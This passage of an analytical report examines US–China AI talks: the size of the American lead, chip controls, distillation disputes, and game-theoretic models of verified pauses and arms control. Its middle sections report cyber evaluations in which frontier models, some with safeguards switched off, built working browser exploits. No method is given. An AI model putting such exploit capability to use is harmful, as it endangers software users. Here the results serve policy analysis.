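| The promise of human control will probably not extend beyond nuclear weapons (McGuire) | Bessent says that it now covers other military decisions; China has not confirmed this |
| Talks may drift into binding limits on American companies (R Street Institute) | The governments have published no binding text |
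| Warnings and exchanges will leave the pace of development alone (implied by Barnett) | Neither government has slowed development as a result of the talks |

The entry on chip controls relies on two reports. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the US trade representative said the subject did not come up in Beijing. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, says it was not part of the New York meeting either. This is only weak evidence against McGuire, because Chinese officials may have raised chips in private or may be waiting until Washington wants something more valuable than a telephone line.

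McGuire's forecast about limits has held, but it was an easy one because nobody has publicly offered China any limits to refuse. Stan adds that Beijing dismissed the American industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. This gives McGuire some support, but it is hard to know how much, since Amodei's version of that proposal came with measures to hold China back.

The military promise is a better test. McGuire thinks nuclear command is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's account of Shenzhen in writing, McGuire would have been wrong about what China is willing to promise, but he could still be right about whether it would comply.

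R Street's warning is hard to reconcile with McGuire's forecasts. If China refuses all meaningful limits, America cannot drift into a treaty with it. The danger R Street describes arises only if China signs a treaty and then cheats or leaves.

The hawks and the advocates of verified limits both expect a dialogue without limits on development, so the absence of limits doesn't show which side is right. If the US relaxed chip controls in return for a Chinese safety promise, that would support the hawks. If the two countries exchanged data-centre locations or agreed to delay a training run, that would show that the dialogue can affect the race. Neither has happened, and even the alert channel was still in development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

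### Replies to both groups

Blumenthal's worry about theft depends on what the officials discuss. A thief might value a set of hacking tests but would have no use for a list of emergency contacts. Cancelling the talks would not stop the theft that McGuire describes, because smuggling and distillation do not depend on dialogue. Talks also let Washington learn about China, as Chu argued in July. Barnett has his own reason to want such intelligence, since governments need to know when a rival is approaching a dangerous capability. Officials will say only what suits them, but their questions can also be informative.

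Small agreements might also prepare the way for larger ones. McGuire concedes that a dialogue could build relationships for serious negotiations later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the September summit's working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

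There is only modest support for this reply in the record. The Geneva talks did not lead to a second round, and trade officials led the dialogue when it resumed in 2026. Contacts made in one round are of little use later if each new round brings in different people.

The reply also cannot reassure both groups at once. If small agreements lead to larger ones, people who want verified limits should welcome the incident channel, but R Street has good reason to fear drift. If they do not, R Street need not worry, but the channel will not lead to restraint.

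McGuire's reading of the Cold War suggests that contacts alone are not enough. He says Washington and Moscow reached no substantive nuclear agreement until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, and then signed two within nine months. He does not want to wait for an AI crisis to frighten governments into agreement, and Barnett's argument adds a reason not to wait, since nobody could recall a dangerous model after its release. The two governments could try Barnett's exchange of data-centre locations without a crisis. The exchange would reveal fairly little, because satellites can already spot many of the largest sites, and if either side refused, that would show how far it is from accepting inspectors.

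## How large the American lead is and what each side can withhold

McGuire estimates that American models are eight months ahead of China's, and Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months. A Chinese state newspaper reported in October 2026 that the gap between the two countries' models had shrunk to about 3 per cent. America's lead in computing power is much larger, and its lead in chipmaking is larger still, so people can disagree in good faith about whether Washington is negotiating from strength.

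### How many months separate the best models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies built every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other analysts express the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a figure of 3 per cent. A percentage is a poor guide because it depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, a model 8 points behind a leader at 169 is less than 5 per cent behind, but those 8 points represent several months of progress.

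Dividing a gap in points by the number of points the best score gains in a year, then multiplying by 12, converts it to months. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model 7 points behind trails by about six months. The alternative is to look up when an American model first reached the same score, but scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that there is rarely an exact match. Choosing the nearest weaker American model overstates the delay, and choosing the nearest stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines, though this hides sudden changes of pace.

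At the end of 2025, two ways of estimating the American lead both put it at about seven and a half to eight months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scored 145.3. At 14 points a year, that 8.7-point gap equals seven and a half months. OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3-Max's score in April, about eight months earlier.

In 2026 the gap in points and the gap in months stopped agreeing. From January, the best open-weight models, the kind that China's leading developers mostly publish, were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. That should mean a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI measured four, which implies that the frontier had gained those points at a rate of 24 a year. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.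 That score was above both the earlier trend and the previous best, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

If the best Chinese model was the usual 8 points behind Astra, it scored about 161 and fell 13 points behind when Fable 5.2 appeared. How many months that represents depends on the pace one assumes:

| Assumed rise in the best score | 8 points behind | 13 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, the trend since September 2024 | 7 months | 11 months |
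| 20 points a year, the actual rise from November 2025 to November 2026 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 24 points a year, implied by Epoch's four-month figure | 4 months | 6.5 months |

It isn't clear which row to use. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. If that is right, Chinese developers might get the same boost later and close some of the gap. The scores also change. Epoch first gave Astra 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) and then revised it to 169, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress at the old pace.

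The gap is also near its widest just after an American release. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top of the index for much more than three months, so the average gap is a better guide for negotiators than the gap after any one launch. The average has been falling. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the gap at four months. A fair summary for late 2026 is a lead of roughly four to eight months, perhaps more for a while after Fable 5.2. Public scores exclude models that companies haven't released, so the lead inside the laboratories could be different.

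For these talks, skill at hacking matters more than the overall score. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six months can be a big difference in practice. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the most capable closed models took full control in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference.

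### Computing power, chipmaking and use

Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a lead of about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that this was America's real advantage, because a country with more chips can use AI across more of its economy even when its rival's models are just as good. It also predicted that China would match American models during 2025, which did not happen.

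The count sorts chips by location, so China's total leaves out the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no cap on how much computing power Chinese customers could rent remotely, and no public figure for how much they rented. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Rented and smuggled chips make the real ratio smaller than seven to one, but nobody outside the cloud companies can say by how much.

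Huawei's main constraint in chipmaking is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. China has other chipmakers, so the national gap is somewhat smaller.

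The two countries' use of AI in the economy is harder to compare. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, and $285.9 billion in US private investment, while China leads in robots. Investment reflects what companies expect from AI rather than how much they use it, and none of these figures establishes a clear leader.

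Chinese open-weight models have spread widely abroad, even in the United States. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese researchers worked with these models at about the same rate. US patents rarely mention them, though Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use them and prefer not to say so in a legal document. The US government can block chip sales to China, but it has no similar control over people who have already downloaded a Chinese model.

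### What each side can withhold

The table lists the main tools each government could use as leverage. The last column is a rough judgement, because neither government has used all of these tools for long enough to measure.

| Held by | Tool | Effect when used | How fast it loses force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips | Less computing power for training and running models | Over several years, as Chinese chipmakers expand; smuggling begins sooner |
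| United States | Chipmaking tools | Holds back the quality and number of Chinese chips | Slowest; probably into the 2030s |
| United States | Remote computing | Stops work on rented chips | Within months, as customers find other providers |
| United States | Access to models | Ends use of the best American models | In four to eight months, as Chinese models catch up |
| China | Rare earths | Halts foreign factories that need magnets | Over years, as other countries build refineries |
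| China | Market access | Costs foreign companies their Chinese sales | Over a few quarters, if they have other buyers |
| China | Restraint in publishing open weights | Keeps a capable model from people who would misuse it | Ends for good when a developer publishes that model |

Chips are the strongest American offer. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the US exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, older Nvidia chips with roughly the same peak speed as the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Three million H200s would match about 37 such centres in peak speed.

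An offer of a particular chip loses value over time, however. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at a common type of AI calculation doubles every 1.43 years. A chip that Washington holds back to bargain with will therefore lose half its speed relative to the newest one in about 17 months. Washington also has a practical reason to be cautious about trading chips for promises, because it cannot take back chips it has sold, whereas China could stop honouring a safety promise the next day.

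Chipmaking tools are different because China needs them to make any advanced chips of its own. Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes and hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch doesn't expect Huawei's first AI chip built this way until 2030. Stewart cites research showing that China is more exposed than America to disruption in the chip supply chain.

Withholding access to models takes effect fastest but gives leverage for the shortest time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. Washington could hardly have used this measure to put pressure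 on Beijing without hurting its allies more, because Anthropic had already kept Mythos from Chinese organisations.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple model to show how such a ban loses its effect over time. It assumes that a country without access has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, whether by building, stealing or copying one. If it finds substitutes at rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ and the chance that it still has none after time t is e^(−λt). With an average wait of six months, which is close to the current gap, the chance that it still has none is 37 per cent after six months and 14 per cent after a year. A ban therefore helps most with a danger that defenders can fix quickly, such as a batch of software flaws.

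China refines most of the world's rare earths, and withholding them can also do harm quickly. After Beijing began requiring export licences for several of these metals in April 2025, some foreign car plants ran short of magnets and stopped production within about two months. The effect fades slowly because refineries take years to build. After losing shipments during a dispute with China in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to cut China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60.

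Access to its market has turned out to be a weaker form of leverage for China, at least against Nvidia. In one quarter of 2025 the company sold none of its H20 chips in China, and H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing was still 50 per cent higher than a year before. As long as the rest of the world is short of AI chips, China cannot do much damage by refusing to buy them.

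Chinese restraint in publishing open weights could be valuable to Washington. In a test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can now run that model, so China can no longer withhold it, but it could offer to hold back the next one until software companies had patched their products. The delay would hurt Chinese developers, who win users abroad with open models, and Beijing would have to impose it on companies it has encouraged to publish.

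### Did the controls slow China?

The two main claims about export controls are that they have kept China short of computing power and that they have pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient and build their own chips. Both could be true, though people usually present them as opposites.

After four years of controls on advanced chips, China has about a tenth of the world's new computing power and a tiny share of the best chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

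For the other claim, Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied software projects related to language models in order to modify them. In the weeks around major American policy announcements, copies of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. The researchers rightly call this an association, because Chinese policy had favoured open source since at least 2015, and good Chinese models would have attracted developers whether or not Washington had acted.

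Efficiency also multiplies whatever computing power a developer has. A Chinese company with the same methods and more chips would presumably have better models, so the success of efficient Chinese models doesn't show that the controls failed. But the gap in models has narrowed while the controls were in force, which does count against them. McGuire's plan to stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months would have to achieve what four years of restrictions have not, though he could fairly answer that smuggling and remote rental seriously weakened those restrictions.

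The most lasting effect of American export controls may be China's push toward domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is accurate, Chinese companies can already train large models without Nvidia, though at greater cost. Overall, the controls probably slowed China's frontier training and limited how widely it can run its models, while giving it a stronger reason to reduce its reliance on American chips.

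### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common in the industry and no law forbids it as such, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of outputs to build competing models.

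In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have drawn closer to American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one reason among several.

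That disagreement matters for leverage. In Commey's model, the rates at which a country finds substitutes by different routes add up, so closing a route lengthens the wait more if that route makes up a larger share of the total rate. Suppose the wait is now six months. Ending distillation would double it to 12 months if distillation accounts for half the total rate, but would raise it to only seven and a half months if it accounts for a fifth. A crackdown could therefore restore a large part of the lead if the American official is right, but if the other account is right, it would add about six weeks and create another grievance.

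The evidence so far fits the more modest version slightly better. Chinese developers have published many efficiency methods of their own, which distillation cannot explain. But Chinese models have also stayed a few months behind the leader without overtaking it, as would tend to happen if their developers relied heavily on distillation. A good test would be a capability that American companies kept entirely private. If Chinese models matched it on the usual schedule, distillation could not be the main cause.

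### Who each side thinks is ahead

Chinese leaders' belief about the gap matters more here than its actual size, because they could wait if they expected to catch up soon. Outsiders can only guess at that belief from what officials and executives say, usually to an audience they want to impress.

American officials say in public that China is well behind when they explain why it came to talks, as Bessent did in May, but that it is catching up by unfair means when they argue for tighter restrictions. Chinese officials avoid giving a number and speak of two leading powers, while the state press celebrates each narrowing of the gap. Chinese executives' views vary more. In January 2026 several technology leaders played down the chance of overtaking America (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). By June the founder of Zhipu was telling Elon Musk that China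 would match Anthropic's best model within the year (Shen, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026, Zhipu founder tells Musk*, 2026). Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

China's behaviour is better evidence than any of this, but it is mixed. Beijing has protested against chip controls at almost every opportunity since 2022, which suggests that it thinks its shortage of computing power is serious. Yet Washington offered H200s with conditions attached, and none had reached China by late May. A desperate government would probably have taken them. The simplest reading is that Chinese leaders see a real disadvantage in chips, expect it to shrink, and do not regard the gap in models as a reason to accept American terms.

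## Whether a lead makes agreement more likely in theory

A government that is ahead in a technology has little reason to accept limits on it, and one that is behind will not want to sign an agreement that keeps it behind. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem with simple models of two rival states. The models show what the effect of America's lead depends on, but they do not settle whether it helps.

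### A worked example

Suppose that the most advanced AI is worth 100 points to the country that gets it first and nothing to the other. If both countries race, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, the leader wins nine times in ten with a large lead and six times in ten with a small one. With a large lead, racing is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63 points to the leader and 7 to the follower. With a small lead, it is worth 42 to the leader and 28 to the follower.

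An agreement that removes the danger leaves the two governments all 100 points to share. They could freeze the current lead, which gives the leader 80 points and the follower 20, or accept equal limits, which give each 50. Each government signs only if the deal is worth more to it than racing.

| Situation | Value of racing (leader / follower) | Freeze (80 / 20) | Equal limits (50 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
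| Large lead that both expect to last | 63 / 7 | Both sign | Leader refuses |
| Small lead that both expect to last | 42 / 28 | Follower refuses | Both sign |
| Large lead that both expect to become small | 42 / 28 | Follower refuses | Both sign |
| Large lead that only the follower expects to become small | 63 / 28 | Follower refuses | Leader refuses |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a lead can affect the terms of a deal and not whether one is possible. If the two governments agree on the leader's chance of winning, they can sign equal limits when that chance is below about 71 per cent and a freeze when it is above. The terms depend on the lead they expect at the end of the race, so a leader that expects to lose its advantage should accept equal limits today.

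The leader and the follower struggle to agree when they expect the lead to change in different ways. In the last row of the table, the leader wants at least 63 points and the follower at least 28. A split of 67 to 33 would satisfy both, but neither of the simple deals does. The US–China talks look most like this case, since McGuire and Amodei want policies that would widen the American lead, while Chinese leaders seem to expect their disadvantage to shrink.

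Fear of the technology matters at least as much as the lead. If the chance of disaster were 10 per cent instead of 30, the two governments in the last row would want at least 81 and 36 points. These add up to more than 100, so no split could satisfy both.

A freeze also has to last. A follower that accepts 20 points and then builds up its computing power under the agreement could later threaten to leave unless it gets 50. It cannot convincingly promise not to do this, so the leader has reason to doubt the deal from the start.

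The leader's promises are no more reliable. If it pays the follower to stay out of the race, it can stop paying once the follower is too far behind to resume. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, explores a deal in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries instead of money. Those discoveries keep the follower able to race again if the leader cheats. In the paper's model, when the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. American policy is currently moving toward sharing less.

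### Whether pressure brings concessions or resistance

In the example, each government treats the other's hostility as fixed, but pressure can change it. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways this can happen. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

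In the spiral model, conciliation is a safer policy than punishment. One state punishes another, wrongly believing this will improve the other's behaviour. The target becomes angry or frightened and takes a harder line. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until two countries with minor differences are close to war.

In the deterrence model, firmness is safer than conciliation. When a state makes a concession to calm its rival, the rival decides that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far.

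The handout suggests asking whether the other state has larger aims than it admits, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether getting what it wants would make it stronger. It also matters whether the other state believes its claim is just, because a government that does will not see a concession as weakness.

For China, the answers to these questions conflict. Chinese officials regard chip controls as unjust, which suggests the spiral model. But China is strong and chips would make it stronger, so there is reason to be careful about letting China have them. Recognition would not strengthen it in that way. The spiral model could therefore be right about American boasting, and the deterrence model about chips.

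Jervis thought that people arguing about such policies should ask what behaviour by the adversary would settle the matter, according to a passage quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes. If the spiral model applies, Beijing should cut contacts and become more secretive after new American restrictions, then relax when Washington does. If the deterrence model applies, Beijing should respond to concessions with new demands and treat later American warnings as bluffs. A single reaction proves little, since a government may harden its position for reasons of its own. Beijing's reactions to both tighter and looser American policy would be much better evidence.

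Jervis (1978) also argues, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, that states that want only security are more likely to cooperate when being cheated does little harm, when defence is easier than attack, and when each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A lead reduces the harm of being cheated only for the leader, which can lose some ground and still be ahead. It doesn't make defensive uses of AI easier to tell from offensive ones.

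### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

A government that is ready to cooperate may still delay because it wants better terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides cooperation into two stages: states first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then each has to stop the other from breaking it. Scholars had mostly studied the second stage and concluded that cooperation is easier when states care about the future, because a cheat then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon showed that caring about the future also makes the bargaining harder, since a government that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out.

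In his model two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. If neither gives in at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are what the first state would get under the two deals, on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the yearly rate at which both states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without a deal. In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent. The average delay is one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. If they discount the future at only 5 per cent, the average delay doubles to two years. If instead the cost of having no deal falls from 5 to 1 for each state, it rises to five years.

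The result depends partly on assuming that only two deals are available. When states can offer any compromise and know each other's interests, they may agree at once. But governments rarely know each other's interests that well, and Fearon notes that long standoffs can also occur when compromise is possible but each side hides how much it needs a deal.

In this model, the more powerful state is the one with less to lose from having no agreement. It holds out longer and tends to get its way. A lead in AI may or may not give America that kind of power. It would if China feared American models and America were comfortable without a deal. But if Amodei is right about runaway agents, having no deal would harm America too.

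Two further results bear on a freeze. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. States also agree sooner when a deal's benefits are short-lived, because less is at stake. A limit that expires after six months should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent ceiling, although the two governments would have to bargain again at each renewal.

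### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

A limit on AI is of little use to either side unless each can check that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for checks is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see can also help their government win a war. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal enough to help win a war, there is no deal that both sides can safely accept.

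In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other tries to stop it by offering a better settlement. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state complies without inspections if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race, λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that spies detect the work if that round fails. The right side is the expected reward, where G is the gain from having the weapon and k is the cost of the attempt.

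Suppose S is 10, λ is 10 per cent, G is 40 and k is 1. The reward for cheating is then 3. If spies have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the work, the penalty is 2.8 and the state cheats. A 30 per cent chance raises the penalty to 3.7, and the state complies. Inspections could raise the chance of detection that far. But if they also revealed weaknesses in the state's defences, the inspecting government might gain more from attacking than from keeping the agreement.

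Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because spies could count them.

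AI laboratories are more like Iraqi bases than battleships, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones or how to break into the centre. When one side has a lead, the two sides face different risks from inspection. The leader risks giving away the methods that keep it ahead, while the follower risks showing a stronger rival where its chips are and how few it has.

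Better monitoring tools do not necessarily solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI itself can make monitoring easier, but that the information they collect can also give a military advantage. The most useful tools would reveal a single fact, such as how much computing power a training run used, and nothing else.

### Gan's model of a pause

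The economist Li Gan makes the most direct argument that a lead helps in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI if each might secretly resume. The question tests proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which America and China would pause for five years from 2035.

In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up, so its progress slows and it takes 12 months to draw level, twice its original lag.

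During a pause by both countries, the gap stays the same but computing power continues to double every six months, so the later a follower cheats, the faster it catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader has this long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan then asks whether the agreement is worth keeping. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. A country whose cheating is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Compared with complying, successful cheating gains 0.7 points and being caught loses 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. But at that rate, cheating would succeed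 68 per cent of the time, which many governments would find too risky.

As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of detecting a breach, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 points pays for at most 0.056 findings a month, where a finding is the discovery of a continuing breach.

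| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Both countries willing to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The limit comes at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, the limit comes earlier, at month 10.9.

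A lead helps agreement because a cheating follower has to close the gap before it gains anything. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the assumed cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could still start an agreement. By this reasoning, America's advantage in chips protects an agreement better than its advantage in models, because the chip advantage slows the last part of the catch-up, when the follower has little left to copy.

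But the same model also gives a reason why a lead could hinder cooperation. In the main version, each country gets an equal share of control if they race. If the leader would get 55 per cent instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the limit falls from month 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 per cent, it falls to month 2.9. A real lead would probably give the leader more time to respond and the follower less reason to comply. Gan does not link these effects, so the model cannot show which would be stronger.

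The dates deserve little weight. Gan fitted the model to a 12-month catch-up time taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the two countries place on survival and control, and also assumes how long the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. The model counts only the financial cost of monitoring, which leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, racing is also a stable outcome.

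Gan's model describes a verified pause, with declared computing power and inspectors in data centres. The American and Chinese governments are discussing nothing like that. The model is a reason to think a lead could help an ambitious agreement last, but it is almost no evidence about why Beijing came to the current talks.

### How knowledge of the rival's progress changes risk-taking

Even if two governments never agree on limits, what they learn about each other can change how carefully they develop AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states that each divide their effort between safety and speed. The winner deploys the technology, and if it has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that hurts both.

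When each state can see the other's capability, the size of the gap strongly affects how safely they act. A follower that knows it is far behind has little to gain by cutting corners, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If the two are close, a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race, so both make it. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, if losing to the rival is almost as bad as a disaster (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), a capability gap of 0.9 or more leads to full safety. A gap of 0.45 leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90 per cent chance.

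When states know only their own capability, a weak one takes more risks because it assumes it is probably behind and does not know by how much. Public knowledge of each state's capability is safer if luck plays a large part in who wins. It is more dangerous if a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory, because close rivals can see how close they are.

This supports part of the case for a lead, since a large and visible lead should make both countries more careful. But hostility can reverse the effect, because a bitter enemy that is far behind may gamble on risky technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, followers hold back from such technology until they catch up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the earlier work as finding that a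 larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

Frontier AI capabilities are only partly public, since anyone can test released models but neither government can see everything in the other's laboratories. Talks that revealed more could reassure a follower that had overestimated the leader, or alarm a leader that had underestimated the follower. Nobody knows how decisive a lead of a few months would be, so nobody can say whether full disclosure would be safer.

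### A dialogue that limits nothing

Most of these obstacles disappear when an agreement contains no limits. An incident channel does not freeze or end the lead, bans no models that either side could hide, and requires no inspectors. In the worked example, suppose that a channel reduces the chance of disaster from 30 to 28 per cent while the race continues. Both countries gain whether the lead is large or small, so in theory they should agree to a channel in either case. Their agreement on one while America was ahead is therefore weak evidence that the lead produced it.

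The size of the lead may affect how much each side cares about making the race safer. With a large lead, the leader gets 1.8 points of the two-point gain and the follower gets 0.2, because the follower did not expect to win much anyway. With a small lead, the split is 1.2 to 0.8. By this calculation, a country that is far behind should be less interested in a safer race, which is the opposite of what Bessent says about China. The example exaggerates the difference, because a real disaster would also destroy things that both countries already have. A follower that feared being harmed by the leader's accidents would have a stronger reason to join an agreement.

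Fearon expected that governments unable to enforce a deal would discuss how to make enforcement possible, settle for vague agreements that served political purposes, or not bargain at all. The September announcements look like vague agreements because they don't define incidents or set thresholds. They could still be sincere, since Fearon also allowed for framework agreements that organise later talks. Work on monitoring tools would suggest that the governments were preparing for limits.

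Jervis's models are more relevant to whether the channel works than to whether it exists. In a spiral of mutual distrust, each side may see even a truthful warning from the other as a trick, and a lead doesn't make the warning more believable.

The size of the lead should begin to matter when the two governments discuss something that could change or reveal it, such as detailed hacking tests, the location of data centres or a limit on training runs. America would then have more secrets to lose, and China would have more reason to fear staying behind permanently. Progress on those subjects would be a far better test of negotiating from strength than progress on the incident channel.

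## How new weapons and technologies reached the US–Soviet agenda

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, but Soviet leaders turned down the American plan. The two governments reached their main agreements later, when the Soviet Union also had a large arsenal. This is not what we would expect if a lead made the weaker side more willing to accept limits.

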